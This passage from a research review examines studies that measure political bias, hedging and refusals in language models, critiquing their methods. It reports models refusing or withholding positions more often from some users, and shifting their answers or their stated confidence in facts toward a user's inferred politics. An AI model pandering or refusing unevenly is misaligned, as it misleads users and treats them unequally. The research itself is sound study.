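Phan and colleagues describe the other failure as a model that adopts whatever slant the prompt invites. They expect such a model to score high for helpfulness and low for sentiment, because each response is manipulative in its own direction. But the judge is told to look for differences between the two responses, and a model that argues equally hard for both sides should show few. On prompts worded "Argue that", Grok 4.1 Fast scored 99.5 percent for helpfulness and 71.0 percent for sentiment, the highest of any model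 on both measures. Willingness to argue whatever the user requests does not seem to lower the sentiment score by itself.

The name Helpfulness Consistency is misleading because the metric averages how helpful the responses are and does not measure whether the two sides get equal help. A model that fully helps one side and refuses the other would score 50 percent, the same as a model that gives every user a partly useful answer. The sentiment score would probably distinguish the two models, but readers would need the average helpfulness for each side to know which one got less help.

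For every pair, the judge also records whether the difference favors the left-coded subject, the right-coded subject or neither, but Phan and colleagues do not report the totals. A model that favored the left in half the pairs and the right in the other half could therefore get the same sentiment score as one that always favored the left. The paper's example about religion favors the left-coded subject, but one example cannot show how common that is.

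Their appendices report one small difference between left and right. To create training material, the researchers asked four models to write two secretly slanted accounts of each of roughly 500 topics, one for the left and one for the right. GPT-5.5 refused or slanted the text the opposite way for 1.9 percent of the right-wing requests (probably nine or ten cases, mostly about identity and race) and none of the left-wing ones. The other three models did so for at most 0.2 percent of requests on either side.

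For 55 percent of the topics, the judge found little or no difference between GPT-5.5's left-wing and right-wing accounts. This suggests that the model tends to avoid slanting its accounts in either direction, and does so slightly more for right-wing requests on a few sensitive subjects.

### The wording of the request

The same model can look evasive or direct depending on how the user phrases the request. These scores are for two of the five wordings, "Tell me how good X is" and "Tell me evidence that supports that X is good", each averaged over all four adjectives.

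| Model | Sentiment, "Tell me how" | Sentiment, "Tell me evidence" | Helpfulness, "Tell me how" | Helpfulness, "Tell me evidence" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 44.8% | 44.5% | 38.9% | 89.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 39.2% | 43.0% | 63.7% | 89.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 32.0% | 46.8% | 53.6% | 96.0% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 18.0% | 38.2% | 75.1% | 94.8% |
| Grok 4.3 | 7.2% | 20.5% | 60.4% | 72.9% |

All five models were more helpful when the user requested evidence. For Claude Opus 4.7, the difference was 50 points, while its sentiment score hardly changed. "Tell me how good gun control is" can sound like a request for the model's own verdict, and Anthropic trains Claude not to volunteer one. A request for evidence makes clear that the user wants one side of the case.

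Some of the hedging that lowers these scores is reasonable. Whether Ronald Reagan was good depends partly on values, so it is sensible for a model to offer two views of him. The judge's instructions allow a brief caveat but count longer discussion of opposing views as a failure. Low helpfulness scores therefore reflect both calibrated and evasive hedging.

The evidence requests are the most relevant to hedging on facts, and the models mostly complied with them. But their sentiment scores in the table ranged from 20.5 to 46.8 percent, so the judge found that the models presented the two sides' evidence quite differently. A test of matched claims should use the same wording for both sides and try several wordings, or its results may depend on one particular phrase.

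Scores have not improved steadily from one version to the next. Among OpenAI's models from GPT-4 to GPT-5.5, helpfulness ranged from 50.8 percent (GPT-5.2) to 87.2 percent, with GPT-5 at 86.8 and GPT-5.5 at 76.3. Sentiment scores varied less, from 27.6 to 42.6 percent. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 12.5 points lower than Gemini 2.5 Pro on helpfulness but almost the same on sentiment. A new version can be much more or less cautious about politics than the previous one while treating the two sides about as symmetrically as before.

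### Pairs with unequal evidence

Most prompts in these tests are for an argument, a story or a judgment, so they do not show how a model states a well-supported claim. A model could write equally strong essays for and against rent control and still hedge whenever a user asked what rent control does to housing supply. It could also answer that question without hedging but write a weak essay for one side.

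Even when a prompt concerns evidence, one side of the pair may have more of it than the other. Polarized Contrastive Pairs, for example, matches veganism with the carnivore diet. Researchers have studied plant-based diets for decades but have done few controlled studies of eating only animal products. If asked for evidence that each diet is good, an honest model would write a stronger answer about veganism, and the judge could mark this as bias toward the left-coded subject.

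The problem can make a model seem to lean toward either side. Karl Marx and Adam Smith form another pair, and most economists would find more support for Smith's account of markets than for Marx's theory of value. A calibrated model that reflected this would seem to lean right.

Anthropic's test has a similar weakness in its analytical tasks. If one user asks for research showing that tax cuts pay for themselves and another asks for research showing that they don't, a model that gave both equally strong support would have to exaggerate the first case or weaken the second. Anthropic's judge rates explanations partly on accuracy, which may reduce the problem, but it still counts a pair as even-handed only when the two responses are similarly helpful.

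A tester could keep the method but replace the opposing positions with matched claims, such as the ones about tax revenue and rent limits. The judge would then rate both answers on Anthropic's existing hedging scale. A difference between the ratings would be much harder to attribute to the evidence.

### The same test on newer models

Phan and colleagues also ran Anthropic's test on newer models, using its prompts and its instructions for the judge.

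| Model | Even-handedness | Opposing perspectives | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 91% | 37% | 8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 90% | 37% | 1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90% | 42% | 3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 82% | 27% | 7% |
| Grok 4.3 | 53% | 30% | 10% |

Grok 4 scored 96 percent for even-handedness in Anthropic's test, so Grok 4.3's 53 percent is a surprising drop. Phan and colleagues do not explain it. Possible causes include a change in the model, a different setup and a different judge.

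The model may have changed between Grok 4 and Grok 4.3, but Phan and colleagues' own test shows little sign of it. On Polarized Contrastive Pairs, Grok 4 averaged 50.5 percent and Grok 4.3 averaged 48.4 percent. The setup may matter more. Anthropic ran Grok 4 with reasoning on and with xAI's system prompt, and it warns that system prompts can noticeably affect even-handedness. Phan and colleagues do not give their settings for Grok 4.3.

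The difference in judges is a weaker explanation. Anthropic used Claude Sonnet 4.5, while Phan and colleagues report using GPT-5.5 to score all the results in their paper. But the recent Claude, Gemini and GPT models scored within about six points of the versions Anthropic had tested, so GPT-5.5 would have to be grading Grok in particular more strictly.

Refusals cannot explain the whole drop either. If Grok 4.3 refused 10 percent of requests and no two refusals fell in the same pair, they would affect 20 percent of pairs, but 47 percent failed the test. Running Grok 4 and Grok 4.3 with the same settings and judge would show whether the model itself had changed. Until someone does that, the two scores are poor evidence that Grok became less even-handed.

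Anthropic also reports on political bias in its system cards, the documents that accompany new models. It describes Claude Opus 4.8 as substantially more likely than Opus 4.7 to acknowledge opposing perspectives in political discussions. In July 2026, it judged Opus 5 comparable to Opus 4.8 across a group of evaluations that included tests of bias. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, released in September, describes the results of a similar group of evaluations as mixed compared with Mythos 5.

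More counterarguments from Opus 4.8 would help someone weighing abortion policy, but they would mislead someone who asked whether tax cuts pay for themselves. The higher average rate of counterarguments could also reflect more hedging for both sides or for only one. Separate rates for left-wing and right-wing requests would show which.

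## Refusals and answers that take no position

When a model refuses a question, the tester has no answer to score for hedging. Dropping those questions can distort the comparison if the model refuses more often when the facts are inconvenient to one side. Answers that take no position cause the same problem in studies that score a model's stance.

A model may decline to answer because of the subject, who is asking, or which political side the claim would hurt. Only the last kind of refusal is evidence that the model treats political sides differently.

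### How refusals can hide a gap

Suppose a tester has ten matched pairs of claims, four of them especially heated. If a model answered everything, it would get these invented hedge scores, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Pairs | Left-inconvenient | Right-inconvenient | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 less heated | 30 | 20 | 10 |
| 4 heated | 80 | 60 | 20 |
| All 10 | 50 | 36 | 14 |

Now suppose the model refuses to assess the four heated left-inconvenient claims instead of hedging on them. Its six remaining left-inconvenient answers average 30, and its ten right-inconvenient answers still average 36. The model seems to hedge slightly more on right-inconvenient facts, even though it refused only left-inconvenient claims. Comparing only the six complete pairs again shows more hedging on left-inconvenient facts, but the gap is 10 points instead of 14 because the four missing pairs had the largest gaps.

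The tester can't know how the model would have answered, but can calculate the limits of the gap. The left-inconvenient average would be 18 if the four missing answers had all scored 0, and 58 if they had all scored 100. The gap therefore lies between −18 and 22 points, a range too wide to show which side the model favours. If the model had refused only one of the heated claims, the range would be 6 to 16 points, and the direction would be clear.

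A method that the economist David Lee published in 2009 gives narrower bounds if the tester assumes that the model answers the right-inconvenient half of a pair whenever it would answer the left-inconvenient half. Four of the ten right-inconvenient answers then have no left-inconvenient counterpart. Removing the four highest of the ten scores gives a gap of 10 points, and removing the four lowest instead gives a gap of −17. These bounds apply only to pairs in which the model would answer both halves.

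Both ranges include zero, so neither can replace the missing answers. The tester should also publish the refusal rate for each side. In this example, readers who saw rates of 40 percent and zero would know not to trust the hedging scores alone.

### An audit that counts refusals

In *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, the political scientist Joan Timoneda treats refusal as a result in its own right. The audit consists of 7,500 conversations with six AI systems. In most of them, a scripted user chats about a topic for seven turns and reveals a view on it. The user then asks a question, such as "So should abortion be legal?", and presses twice for a direct answer. In the rest, the user asks the question without first revealing a view.

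The user's view was assigned at random, so any difference in how a system treated two kinds of user must come from what they said or from chance. On abortion, Catalan independence and climate change, users held one of five views, for example strongly conservative, moderately conservative, undecided, moderately liberal or strongly liberal. On Nazism, the user was either neutral or sympathetic to the Nazi period. The fifth topic, pineapple on pizza, was a control with nothing at stake. Each system had 50 conversations with each kind of user on each topic.

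Two judge models decided whether each answer took a position. "I think both sides have real merit" counted as a position because it expressed the model's own view. A list of each side's arguments counted as a refusal if the model declined to choose between them. The audit's refusal rates therefore include answers that take no position and are much higher than those in Anthropic's mirrored-prompt test, where no model refused more than 9 percent of requests.

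It is hard to decide which answers count as refusals. When a user with no stated preference asked about pizza, the two judges together put DeepSeek's refusal rate at 90 percent, while one of them alone put it at 18 percent. Timoneda also scored 700 abortion answers by hand, from a pilot with an earlier GPT model. The judges excluded 555 of these, nearly all as refusals, but 208 of the 555 had hand scores slightly on the side of legal abortion, so an answer can lean toward one side without stating a position.

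### Who gets an answer on abortion

Timoneda sorts the systems into five types, according to whom they answer and whether their position changes with the user.

- An engager answers most users and adjusts its position to them.
- A conditional engager seldom takes a position, but adjusts it to the user when it does.
- A selective abstainer answers some kinds of user much more often than others.
- An abstainer takes almost no positions with anyone.
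- A fixed-position system gives most users the same answer.

No system had a fixed position on abortion.

| System | Answers with no position | Type | Users who got fewer positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 7% | Engager | Conservatives |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 76% | Conditional engager | Conservatives |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 78% | Conditional engager | Conservatives |
| Grok 4.3 | 85% | Conditional engager | No clear difference |
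| Claude Opus 4.8 | 92% | Selective abstainer | Everyone except strong conservatives |
| Gemma 4 31B | 100% | Abstainer | No difference |

Claude took a position in 48 of its 139 answers to strongly conservative users (35 percent), and in 5 percent or fewer of its answers to every other group. Some of those 48 answers favoured legal abortion and some opposed it, so Claude wasn't simply agreeing with the users.

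The script may help explain the difference. The strongly conservative user wants abortion to be "completely illegal, no exceptions". Claude's earlier replies to this user included arguments for exceptions such as rape and ectopic pregnancy, which can kill the woman. A total ban may have given Claude something specific to dispute. A strongly conservative user who accepted those exceptions would be a useful comparison.

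The audit's estimates imply that GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek took no position about 13 percentage points more often with strongly conservative users than with strongly liberal ones, and Mistral about 24 points more often. Claude took no position about 24 points more often with strongly liberal users.

These are differences between users. Whether abortion should be legal is a question of values, so a model that declines to answer it is not avoiding a well-supported claim. But a model that answers only some users treats people unequally, even if it would be reasonable to decline to answer everyone.

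The refusals also weaken the audit's findings about the models' positions. When DeepSeek did take a position, that position moved 1.53 points on a 0-to-10 scale for each step in the user's views. Scoring every refusal as a neutral 5 cuts that to 0.36. If the missing positions could have been anything, the figure could be between −2.04 and 2.76. GPT-5.5 answered so often that its range, from 0.32 to 1.08, stays above zero.

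A system's type on one topic doesn't predict its type on another. On Catalan independence, Claude took no position in 96 percent of answers, with no difference between users, while DeepSeek did so in only 35 percent. Grok did so in 70 percent, more often with supporters of independence than with supporters of Spanish unity. The estimated difference between the strongest supporters on each side was about 52 percentage points.

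### Firm answers on settled questions

Claude was no longer cautious when the user asked whether humans are the main cause of climate change and whether it is a serious threat. Claude, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek took a position every time, and Mistral almost always did. On a scale where 10 means full agreement with the scientific consensus, all four averaged at least 9.8 with both the most sceptical and the most accepting users.

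The audit counts five systems as keeping the same position for every user on climate change and Nazism, but one of them, Gemma, often took no position on climate change when answering sceptics. It took one in 52 and 58 percent of its answers to the two sceptical groups, compared with at least 96 percent for everyone else. A study that scored only the positions taken would have missed most of this difference. On vaccine safety, a topic Timoneda added after the main study, Gemma also withheld positions from sceptics.

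Grok always answered questions about climate but gave sceptics weaker answers. Its answers averaged 6.8 with strongly sceptical users and 9.6 with users who had revealed nothing. About a quarter of its answers to sceptics agreed with them outright.

All six systems condemned Nazism to both kinds of user, though this result depends partly on a correction to the scores. When the user asked for a straight answer without caveats, most systems replied with a few words, often just "Yes". The judges, who did not see the question, scored many of these replies as neutral or even as a defence of Nazism. Timoneda rescored them as full condemnation. Judges in a hedging test should also see the question, or they may misread the most direct answers.

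Four systems stated the evidence on climate change firmly to everyone, which suggests that models don't avoid every politically heated subject. Claude, DeepSeek and Mistral were direct about the settled fact of climate change but cautious about abortion, where values are contested, as a calibrated model should be.

But the climate finding is inconvenient mainly to the right, and neither main American party defends Nazism, so the audit includes no settled claim that is inconvenient to the left. It therefore can't distinguish a model that states all settled facts firmly from one that is firm only about facts inconvenient to the right. The same script could distinguish them if it also asked whether local rent limits have improved affordable housing.

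### How Grok changed between versions

A new version of a system can change which users get an answer. Timoneda used the same abortion script with Grok 3 in February 2026, five months before testing Grok 4.3.

Grok 3 took a position in no more than 8 percent of its answers to the opening question and the first request for a direct answer. At the second request, it took one with 56 percent of strongly liberal users and 68 percent of moderately liberal ones. It took a position with strongly conservative users only twice. Grok 4.3 took positions more readily, doing so with 34 percent of strongly liberal users at the opening question. By the second request, it did so with 62 percent of moderately conservative users and 32 percent of strongly conservative ones.

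Grok's average position changed only from 5.10 to 4.72 with refusals scored as a neutral 5, so an audit that tracked the average would have detected little. The comparison is limited because it relies on a single judge and the February data were not part of the preregistered study. It also can't show whether xAI, Grok's developer, intended the change.

### When conservative users get more refusals

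A second study found that some models, including a Claude model, refused more often when the user was described as conservative. In *Framing the Narrative*, Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) gave models short biographies of invented users, then asked them survey questions on contentious topics, to be answered on a five-point scale. The biographies covered 2,700 profiles that varied by ideology, race, gender, age and education. In three models, refusal rates differed clearly by the user's ideology before the researchers repeated the refused questions.

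| Model | Conservative users | Neutral users | Liberal users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 34.6% | 33.3% | 21.2% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 25.5% | 11.9% | 16.2% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 13.5% | 7.0% | 3.1% |

The refusal rates for neutral users show that the gap between conservatives and liberals arises differently in each model. Llama 3.1 8B, an older model, refused conservative and neutral users about equally often, so its gap comes from refusing liberals less often. Claude Haiku 5.5 refused both liberals and conservatives more often than neutral users, but the increase was larger for conservatives. Llama 4 Scout refused conservatives more often, and liberals less often, than neutral users.

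Even after repeated attempts, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite gave no usable rating for 47 percent of conservative profiles and 37 percent of liberal ones. Most of these replies discussed the issue without choosing a number. Its explicit refusals varied little with the user's ideology, so counting only those would have hidden the gap. GPT-6 Luna refused only 2.4 percent of questions and showed no large gap by ideology, and the other open-weight models with enough data refused less than 1 percent.

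Llama 3.1 8B's refusal rate varied more by users' race than by whether they were conservative or liberal. It refused 43 percent of questions from Indigenous users and 25 to 31 percent of those from every other racial group.

The two studies seem to disagree about Claude. Opus 4.8 answered strongly conservative users more often than others, while Haiku 5.5 answered conservatives less often. The difference between the models may be enough to explain this, but the tests also differed. In Timoneda's conversations, the user argued for a particular abortion policy, and Claude could explain its answer at any length. Haiku was given a one-word label for the user, "conservative", and had to answer with a number. It therefore had no demand for a total ban to argue against, and it couldn't describe the exceptions that Opus defended.

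The disagreement doesn't extend to every system, because GPT-5.5, DeepSeek and Mistral also withheld positions on abortion from conservatives more often. Running both tests on both Claude models would show how much of the difference comes from the model and how much from the method.

Refusals also leave some doubt about whether Haiku's stated positions differ with the user's politics. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues found that its answers to liberal and conservative users differed by 0.62 points on the five-point scale, or 0.58 when they compared only questions and profiles with answers in both conditions. Under worst-case assumptions about the missing answers, the gap could be anywhere from −0.05 to 1.15, a range that barely includes zero.

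### Refusals that depend on the subject or language

Models also differ in which subjects they are cautious about. Haiku refused 72 percent of the abortion questions but only 4.5 percent of those about Gaza. Llama 3.1 8B refused Gaza questions most, at 59 percent. A tester measuring caution caused by a subject's salience therefore shouldn't assume that one sensitive subject represents the others.

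Refusals can change even when the subject stays the same. In *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, Barmettler (2026) asked nine models to vote yes or no on 48 real Swiss referendum proposals. The questions used official texts in German, French, Italian and Romansh, at three levels of detail. Barmettler counted ambiguous and multi-paragraph replies as refusals because the prompt demanded a one-word vote.

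Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 98 percent of the proposals when it saw a short German summary, but only 13 percent when it saw the full text. Grok 4.20 instead refused more often when given more detail in French or German. With the two longer versions, it refused 50 to 73 percent of the proposals in French and 22 to 27 percent in German, compared with under 9 percent in the other conditions. Conclusions about these models could therefore differ considerably depending on the language and prompt length tested.

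Mistral Large's votes show how refusals can distort a result. With the short summaries, 17 percent of its votes in German were yes, compared with 82 percent in Romansh. But it refused 42 percent of the Romansh questions, so the 82 percent comes from about 28 votes. If the missing votes had all been no, the rate would have been 48 percent, and if they had all been yes, about 90 percent. In either case, Mistral would have voted yes more often in Romansh than in German, but the size of the difference is uncertain.

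A model can also be cautious by voting no. With the short German summaries, Grok rejected 91 percent of the proposals where yes was the progressive choice and 94 percent of those where it was the conservative choice. Mistral rejected 78 and 88 percent, respectively. Neither difference was statistically significant, so Barmettler attributes the rejections to an aversion to change. A tester who used only progressive proposals could have mistaken this for a right-wing bias.

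### Refusing one side of a pair

Mirrored prompts can reveal when a model refuses a request about one side but answers it about the other. *Poli-Bias* used 5,600 pairs of prompts about invented conflicts between countries. The second prompt in each pair swapped the attacker and the victim. The seven open-weight models had to classify the attack under international law, rate its severity, or defend one of the countries.

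A judge recorded whether each response refused the task or rejected its premise, for example by calling the described events false. All the scenarios were set in the future, so neither version of a scenario could match a past event. Refusing only one version counted as unequal treatment, but refusing both did not. For some models, these one-sided refusals and rejected premises accounted for much of the measured disparity. The study also calculated scores without them, to measure unequal analysis separately from unequal willingness to answer.

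Every model treated countries in conflict or political tension less evenly than fictional countries or real ones without a recent conflict. The latter two groups provide a baseline, because two long answers always differ somewhat, even when no political loyalty is involved. But the test used countries rather than political parties, and invented attacks rather than well-supported claims, so the results do not show that models refuse facts inconvenient to the left or right.

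The same count would work for matched claims. Suppose a model answers both claims in 71 of 126 pairs, refuses both in 30, refuses only the left-inconvenient claim in 20 and refuses only the right-inconvenient claim in 5. Only the 25 pairs with a single refusal can show an asymmetry, because the 30 double refusals, which may reflect general caution, apply equally to both sides. A model with no asymmetry would split the 25 about evenly, and chance would produce a split at least as uneven as 20 to 5 only about 0.4 percent of the time.

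## Partisan lean and the effect of who is asking

Far more studies measure partisan lean than hedging, and most of them place language models left of centre. This is only indirect evidence that models soften facts that are inconvenient for the left, because most of these studies test values rather than facts, and because a model's answers also change with what it infers about the user.

### Lean in everyday writing requests

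*IssueBench* (Röttger, Hinck and colleagues, 2025) measured lean in the kind of writing that people request from chatbots. The researchers took 3,916 request templates, such as "write a blog about", and 212 political issues from real conversations. Each issue had a neutral, a positive and a negative version ("capitalism", "capitalism being good" and "capitalism being bad"), which made about 2.49 million prompts. They ran 1,000 templates on eight models from 2024, all now old. One of the eight, Llama 3.1 70B, also classified the stance of every response on a five-point scale.

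Even with neutral prompts, the models usually took a consistent stance. At least half of GPT-4o-mini's responses had the same rating on 180 of the 212 issues, and on 111 of those 180 that rating was positive or negative. Some of these stances are unobjectionable, since 25 of the issues were crimes or hateful ideologies, such as domestic violence and white supremacy.

The researchers could compare the models with Democratic and Republican voters on 20 issues, using the voters' answers to questions on the website iSideWith. The models were closer to the Democrats on all but three. On a scale from −1 (complete opposition) to 1 (complete support), the models were on average about 0.3 from the Democrats and 0.8 from the Republicans. Sometimes the models went further than either party. On the death penalty, for example, Democrats were almost evenly split, at −0.04, while the models scored about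 −0.5.

IssueBench also records a kind of hedging, a brief mention of the other side. GPT-4o-mini usually added one on 77 issues when users requested a positive text and on 86 when they requested a negative text. These counts don't show which political side got more caveats, because positive texts favor the right on some issues, such as capitalism, and the left on others, such as gender-inclusive language. Sorting the requests by political side would give a hedging rate for each side.

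One result does connect lean with hedging. On issues where GPT-4o-mini more often answered neutral prompts with only positive statements, it less often wrote an unhedged attack when asked for one (correlation −0.65). It didn't refuse most requests for an attack on any issue, so it probably wrote hedged ones instead. It was most positive about social justice and environmental policy, so users who wanted to argue against those policies probably got more caveats.

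That is still weak evidence about facts, because the users wanted arguments and some of the issues, such as helping the homeless, have few opponents. The classifier was also least reliable at telling hedged texts from unhedged ones. Its macro F1 score, where 1 is perfect, was 0.77 on the full scale and 0.88 when Röttger and colleagues ignored that distinction.

### How Americans rate the answers

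Researchers at Stanford and Dartmouth had people, rather than a classifier, judge the slant. Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) reports 180,126 evaluations by 10,007 Americans, who compared anonymized answers from 24 models on 30 political topics. Democrats and Republicans agreed that nearly all the models favoured Democratic views.

*Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) reports that people saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning on 18 of the 30 questions. The perceived slant of OpenAI's models was four times that of Google's. On average, people could not distinguish Google's or DeepSeek's models from neutral.

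Democrats saw the slant too, so Republican suspicion of technology companies can't explain the result. But the ratings don't show whether an answer was accurate. Andrew Hall, one of the researchers, told Harrison that an answer can seem neutral without being correct, and vice versa.

When asked about the death penalty, a model from Alibaba argued for abolition, and raters saw its answer as left-leaning. A Google model that the researchers had instructed to be neutral gave strong arguments for both sides and concluded that there was "no widespread consensus". Neutral answers like this used words such as "balance" and "complex" more often, and people trusted them more.

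That is a fair answer on the death penalty. The same wording would be evasive if a user asked whether local rent limits had improved affordable housing, but raters might still prefer it. Hall thinks people may see a plain statement of facts as biased, and he and his colleagues plan to study questions on which the facts are clear. Until they have done that study, a high rating for neutrality is not evidence that a model hedges appropriately on facts.

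### The Washington Post's test

In June 2026, The Washington Post asked six models questions from the same researchers. A reporter read each answer and recorded whether it contained left-leaning arguments, right-leaning arguments or both (Schaul, 2026, *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*). The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* lists the results for each model.

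| Model | Answers with only left-leaning arguments |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 70% |
| Arya (from the right-wing site Gab) | 50% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 43% |
| Grok 4.3 | 40% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7% |

GPT-5.5 gave only right-leaning arguments once. Gemini gave both sides in 93 percent of its answers, and Claude did so in 57 percent.

With about 30 questions, a result near 50 percent has a margin of error of about 18 points. The differences between Arya, Claude and Grok could therefore be due to chance, but the gap between GPT-5.5 and Gemini is too large to be.

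The main criticism of the test is that its instructions limited each answer to 30 words at a ninth-grade reading level. The Stanford and Dartmouth researchers had used otherwise the same instructions but allowed longer answers. Anthropic told Schaul that the test did not reflect how most people use its products, and that Claude generally has more room for context. OpenAI said it could not replicate the findings, and Google could not reproduce Gemini's one-sided answers.

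A 30-word limit leaves room for a conclusion and perhaps one reason, so a model that would normally also give the opposing argument has to leave something out. One critic reran the test and found that the share of GPT-5.5's answers with only left-leaning arguments fell from about 80 percent to 62 percent without the word limit, and to 34 percent without any of the instructions. Claude's share fell from 38 percent to 17 percent and then to 9 percent.

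The choice of questions has also drawn criticism. One question was whether the United States should use its military to conquer new territory for resources, and the test counted "yes" as the right-leaning answer, though many conservatives would say no. The Decoder adds that right-leaning positions on some of the topics conflict with scientific consensus or universal human rights, so an answer that omitted them would not necessarily be biased.

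The critic kept only the 19 questions on which each side's answer had the support of at least 30 percent of its own party. On these, 16 percent of GPT-5.5's answers contained only left-leaning arguments and 81 percent contained both sides, which leaves about 3 percent with only right-leaning arguments. The sample is small and other language models scored the answers, but the results suggest that the lean is smaller in ordinary use, though still present.

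The word limit explains much of the 80 percent, but not why the answers favored the left. An even-handed model that had to drop one side's argument would drop the left's about as often as the right's. The Post's test is therefore reasonable evidence that GPT-5.5 leans left, but poor evidence of how one-sided its ordinary answers are. A hedging test should let models answer at their normal length, because a strict word limit removes the caveats the test is meant to count.

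### From lean to hedging

Most of the questions in these studies are about what a government should do. The Post's test therefore reasonably treats both-sides answers as balanced, though such answers would count as evasive on a test of well-supported claims.

The ranking of the models could therefore reverse. GPT-5.5 was the most slanted model in the Post's test, but if it answers questions about facts as directly as it answers questions about values, it would state flatly that the 2017 tax cuts did not pay for themselves and that rent limits have not improved affordable housing. Its level of hedging would then be correct on both claims. If Gemini gives both sides each time, as it did when asked about military conquest, it would show salience-driven caution.

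But GPT-5.5 could also soften only the rent finding, in line with its lean. The Post's results fit either possibility.

A model's average lean is also a poor guide to its lean on any single subject. In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) had 43 models vote on bills in Congress and Supreme Court cases and answer survey questions. The models looked fairly moderate overall, but only because strongly partisan positions on different topics offset each other. The same model could be to the left of committed Democrats on one issue and to the right of committed Republicans on another. In the Post's test, Grok gave exclusively left-leaning arguments more often than exclusively right-leaning ones, but took an exclusively right-leaning position on transgender rights.

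A tester could learn more from partisan lean by measuring it topic by topic. If a model hedged most on claims inconvenient to the left in the topics where it leaned furthest left, and the claims were matched for evidence and salience, the lean and the hedging would probably have a common cause. The GPT-4o-mini result in IssueBench suggests this is worth checking.

### Who the model assumes is asking

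A model's partisan lean also varies with the user. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Petter Törnberg and Michelle Schimmel asked six models the same political questions with and without a sentence about the person asking. One version of the prompt began "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question", and another replaced "conservative Republican" with "progressive Democrat".

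In April 2026, the researchers tested models including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The main comparison used 500 multiple-choice Pew Research survey questions on which Democrats and Republicans had differed most. For each question, the researchers measured whether the model's answer was closer to those of Democratic or Republican respondents.

| What the prompt revealed about the user | Answers closer to Democrats, range across six models |
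|---|---|
| Progressive Democrat | 85–93% |
| Nothing | 70–77% |
| Conservative Republican | 14–43% |

The models gave nearly the same answers to a user who claimed to be a university researcher auditing AI as to one who said nothing about themselves, so they were not simply reacting to the presence of an extra sentence.

The researchers also measured how far the answers moved towards the user's party, on a scale from 0 to 1. With a conservative user, the six models' answers moved between 0.060 and 0.092 towards Republicans. With a progressive user, they moved only 0.003 to 0.017 towards Democrats. The average shift towards Republicans was about eight times the average shift towards Democrats.

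Törnberg and Schimmel argue that the models already assume the user leans Democratic, so the word "progressive" gives them little new information. To test this, the researchers asked the models which answer the user wanted to hear on the 30 most partisan questions. With no information about the user, the models chose the Democrats' preferred answer 75 percent of the time. They chose it 87 percent of the time for a progressive user and 19 percent of the time for a conservative one.

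If they are right, audits that give no information about the user partly measure how models respond to a presumed progressive. In a hedging test, a model might likewise soften the finding on rent because a presumed progressive would probably dislike it, but state the same finding flatly to a conservative.

### Other explanations for the shift

A simpler explanation is that the models had little room to move left. Their answers were already closer to Democrats on 70 to 77 percent of the questions, so that share could rise by at most 30 points but could fall by 70 or more. The two shifts are similar as fractions of the available room. Using the midpoint of each range, the progressive label moved the share a little over half the way to 100 percent, and the conservative label moved it about 60 percent of the way to zero.

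The unequal shifts alone can't show whether a model already answers as if the user were progressive or leans left with everyone, because either would leave it little room to adjust for a progressive user. Törnberg and Schimmel see this ceiling as part of their account, which is the first of these explanations.

The researchers also considered whether training had made models resist conservative cues. If it had, the models that leaned furthest left should have shifted least for a conservative user. Instead, they shifted most, with a correlation of 0.80 between lean and shift. This counts against resistance, but with only six models the correlation is not statistically significant, and models that started further left also had further to move.

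Another possibility is that the models treat "As a conservative Republican" as an instruction to answer like one. The researchers concede that this almost certainly explains some of the shift. But they found a weaker version of the same pattern when the user claimed to work for the conservative Heritage Foundation or the progressive Center for American Progress, and a model is less likely to treat a statement about the user's employer as an instruction.

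The rightward shift is unlikely to be due to chance, since it persisted in three more runs and in a run with the temperature at zero. The leftward shift is less certain, because the progressive label had no overall effect when averaged over four runs on a related measure. The ratio of eight to one is therefore a poor measure of the asymmetry's size, because its denominator is close to zero.

The evidence on who models think is asking is mixed. When the researchers asked models to describe the person asking, the models mentioned a researcher, pollster or similar figure in 94 percent of 353 descriptions and cited the multiple-choice format as the clue in 91 percent. But on a scale from 1 (very liberal) to 7 (very conservative), the descriptions averaged 3.9, almost exactly in the middle. The 75 percent figure could also arise if models treat the Democrats' answer as correct and assume that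 anyone asking wants the correct answer.

A smaller experiment tested three users with no stated politics, again on the 30 most partisan questions. Answers to an "ordinary American" or a retiree moved right by a little over 0.03, and answers to a student hardly moved, while answers to a conservative Republican moved by 0.47. So either the models assume that ordinary Americans also want left-leaning answers, or most of the default lean has little to do with who is asking. The experiment clearly shows that models adjust to a user's stated politics, but it is much less clear that their answers to everyone else lean left because they assume the user is progressive.

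### Different confidence in the same fact

The models in that audit answered with a single letter, so the researchers could not measure hedging. Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues came closer to measuring it in *AI Pandering* (2026). They had language models play users with different political outlooks and talk with ChatGPT and Grok over several turns about immigration, election integrity and vaccine safety. The simulated users never stated their ideology, so the chatbots had to infer it from the conversation.

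The chatbots expressed different levels of confidence in the same facts, depending on the user's inferred ideology. They also recommended different news sources, and moved towards the user's initial view in 60 to 90 percent of conversations. The effect was strongest for users with extreme views and appeared early in the conversation.

If a chatbot tells one user that a vaccine is safe and another that it is "generally considered" safe, the second user gets a hedge that the evidence doesn't require. This form of accommodation matters most for a hedging test. The study shows that a model's confidence can depend on the user, but it doesn't show that models hedge more on facts inconvenient to one side. It has not been peer reviewed, and its topics don't include an obvious claim inconvenient to the left to compare with vaccine safety.

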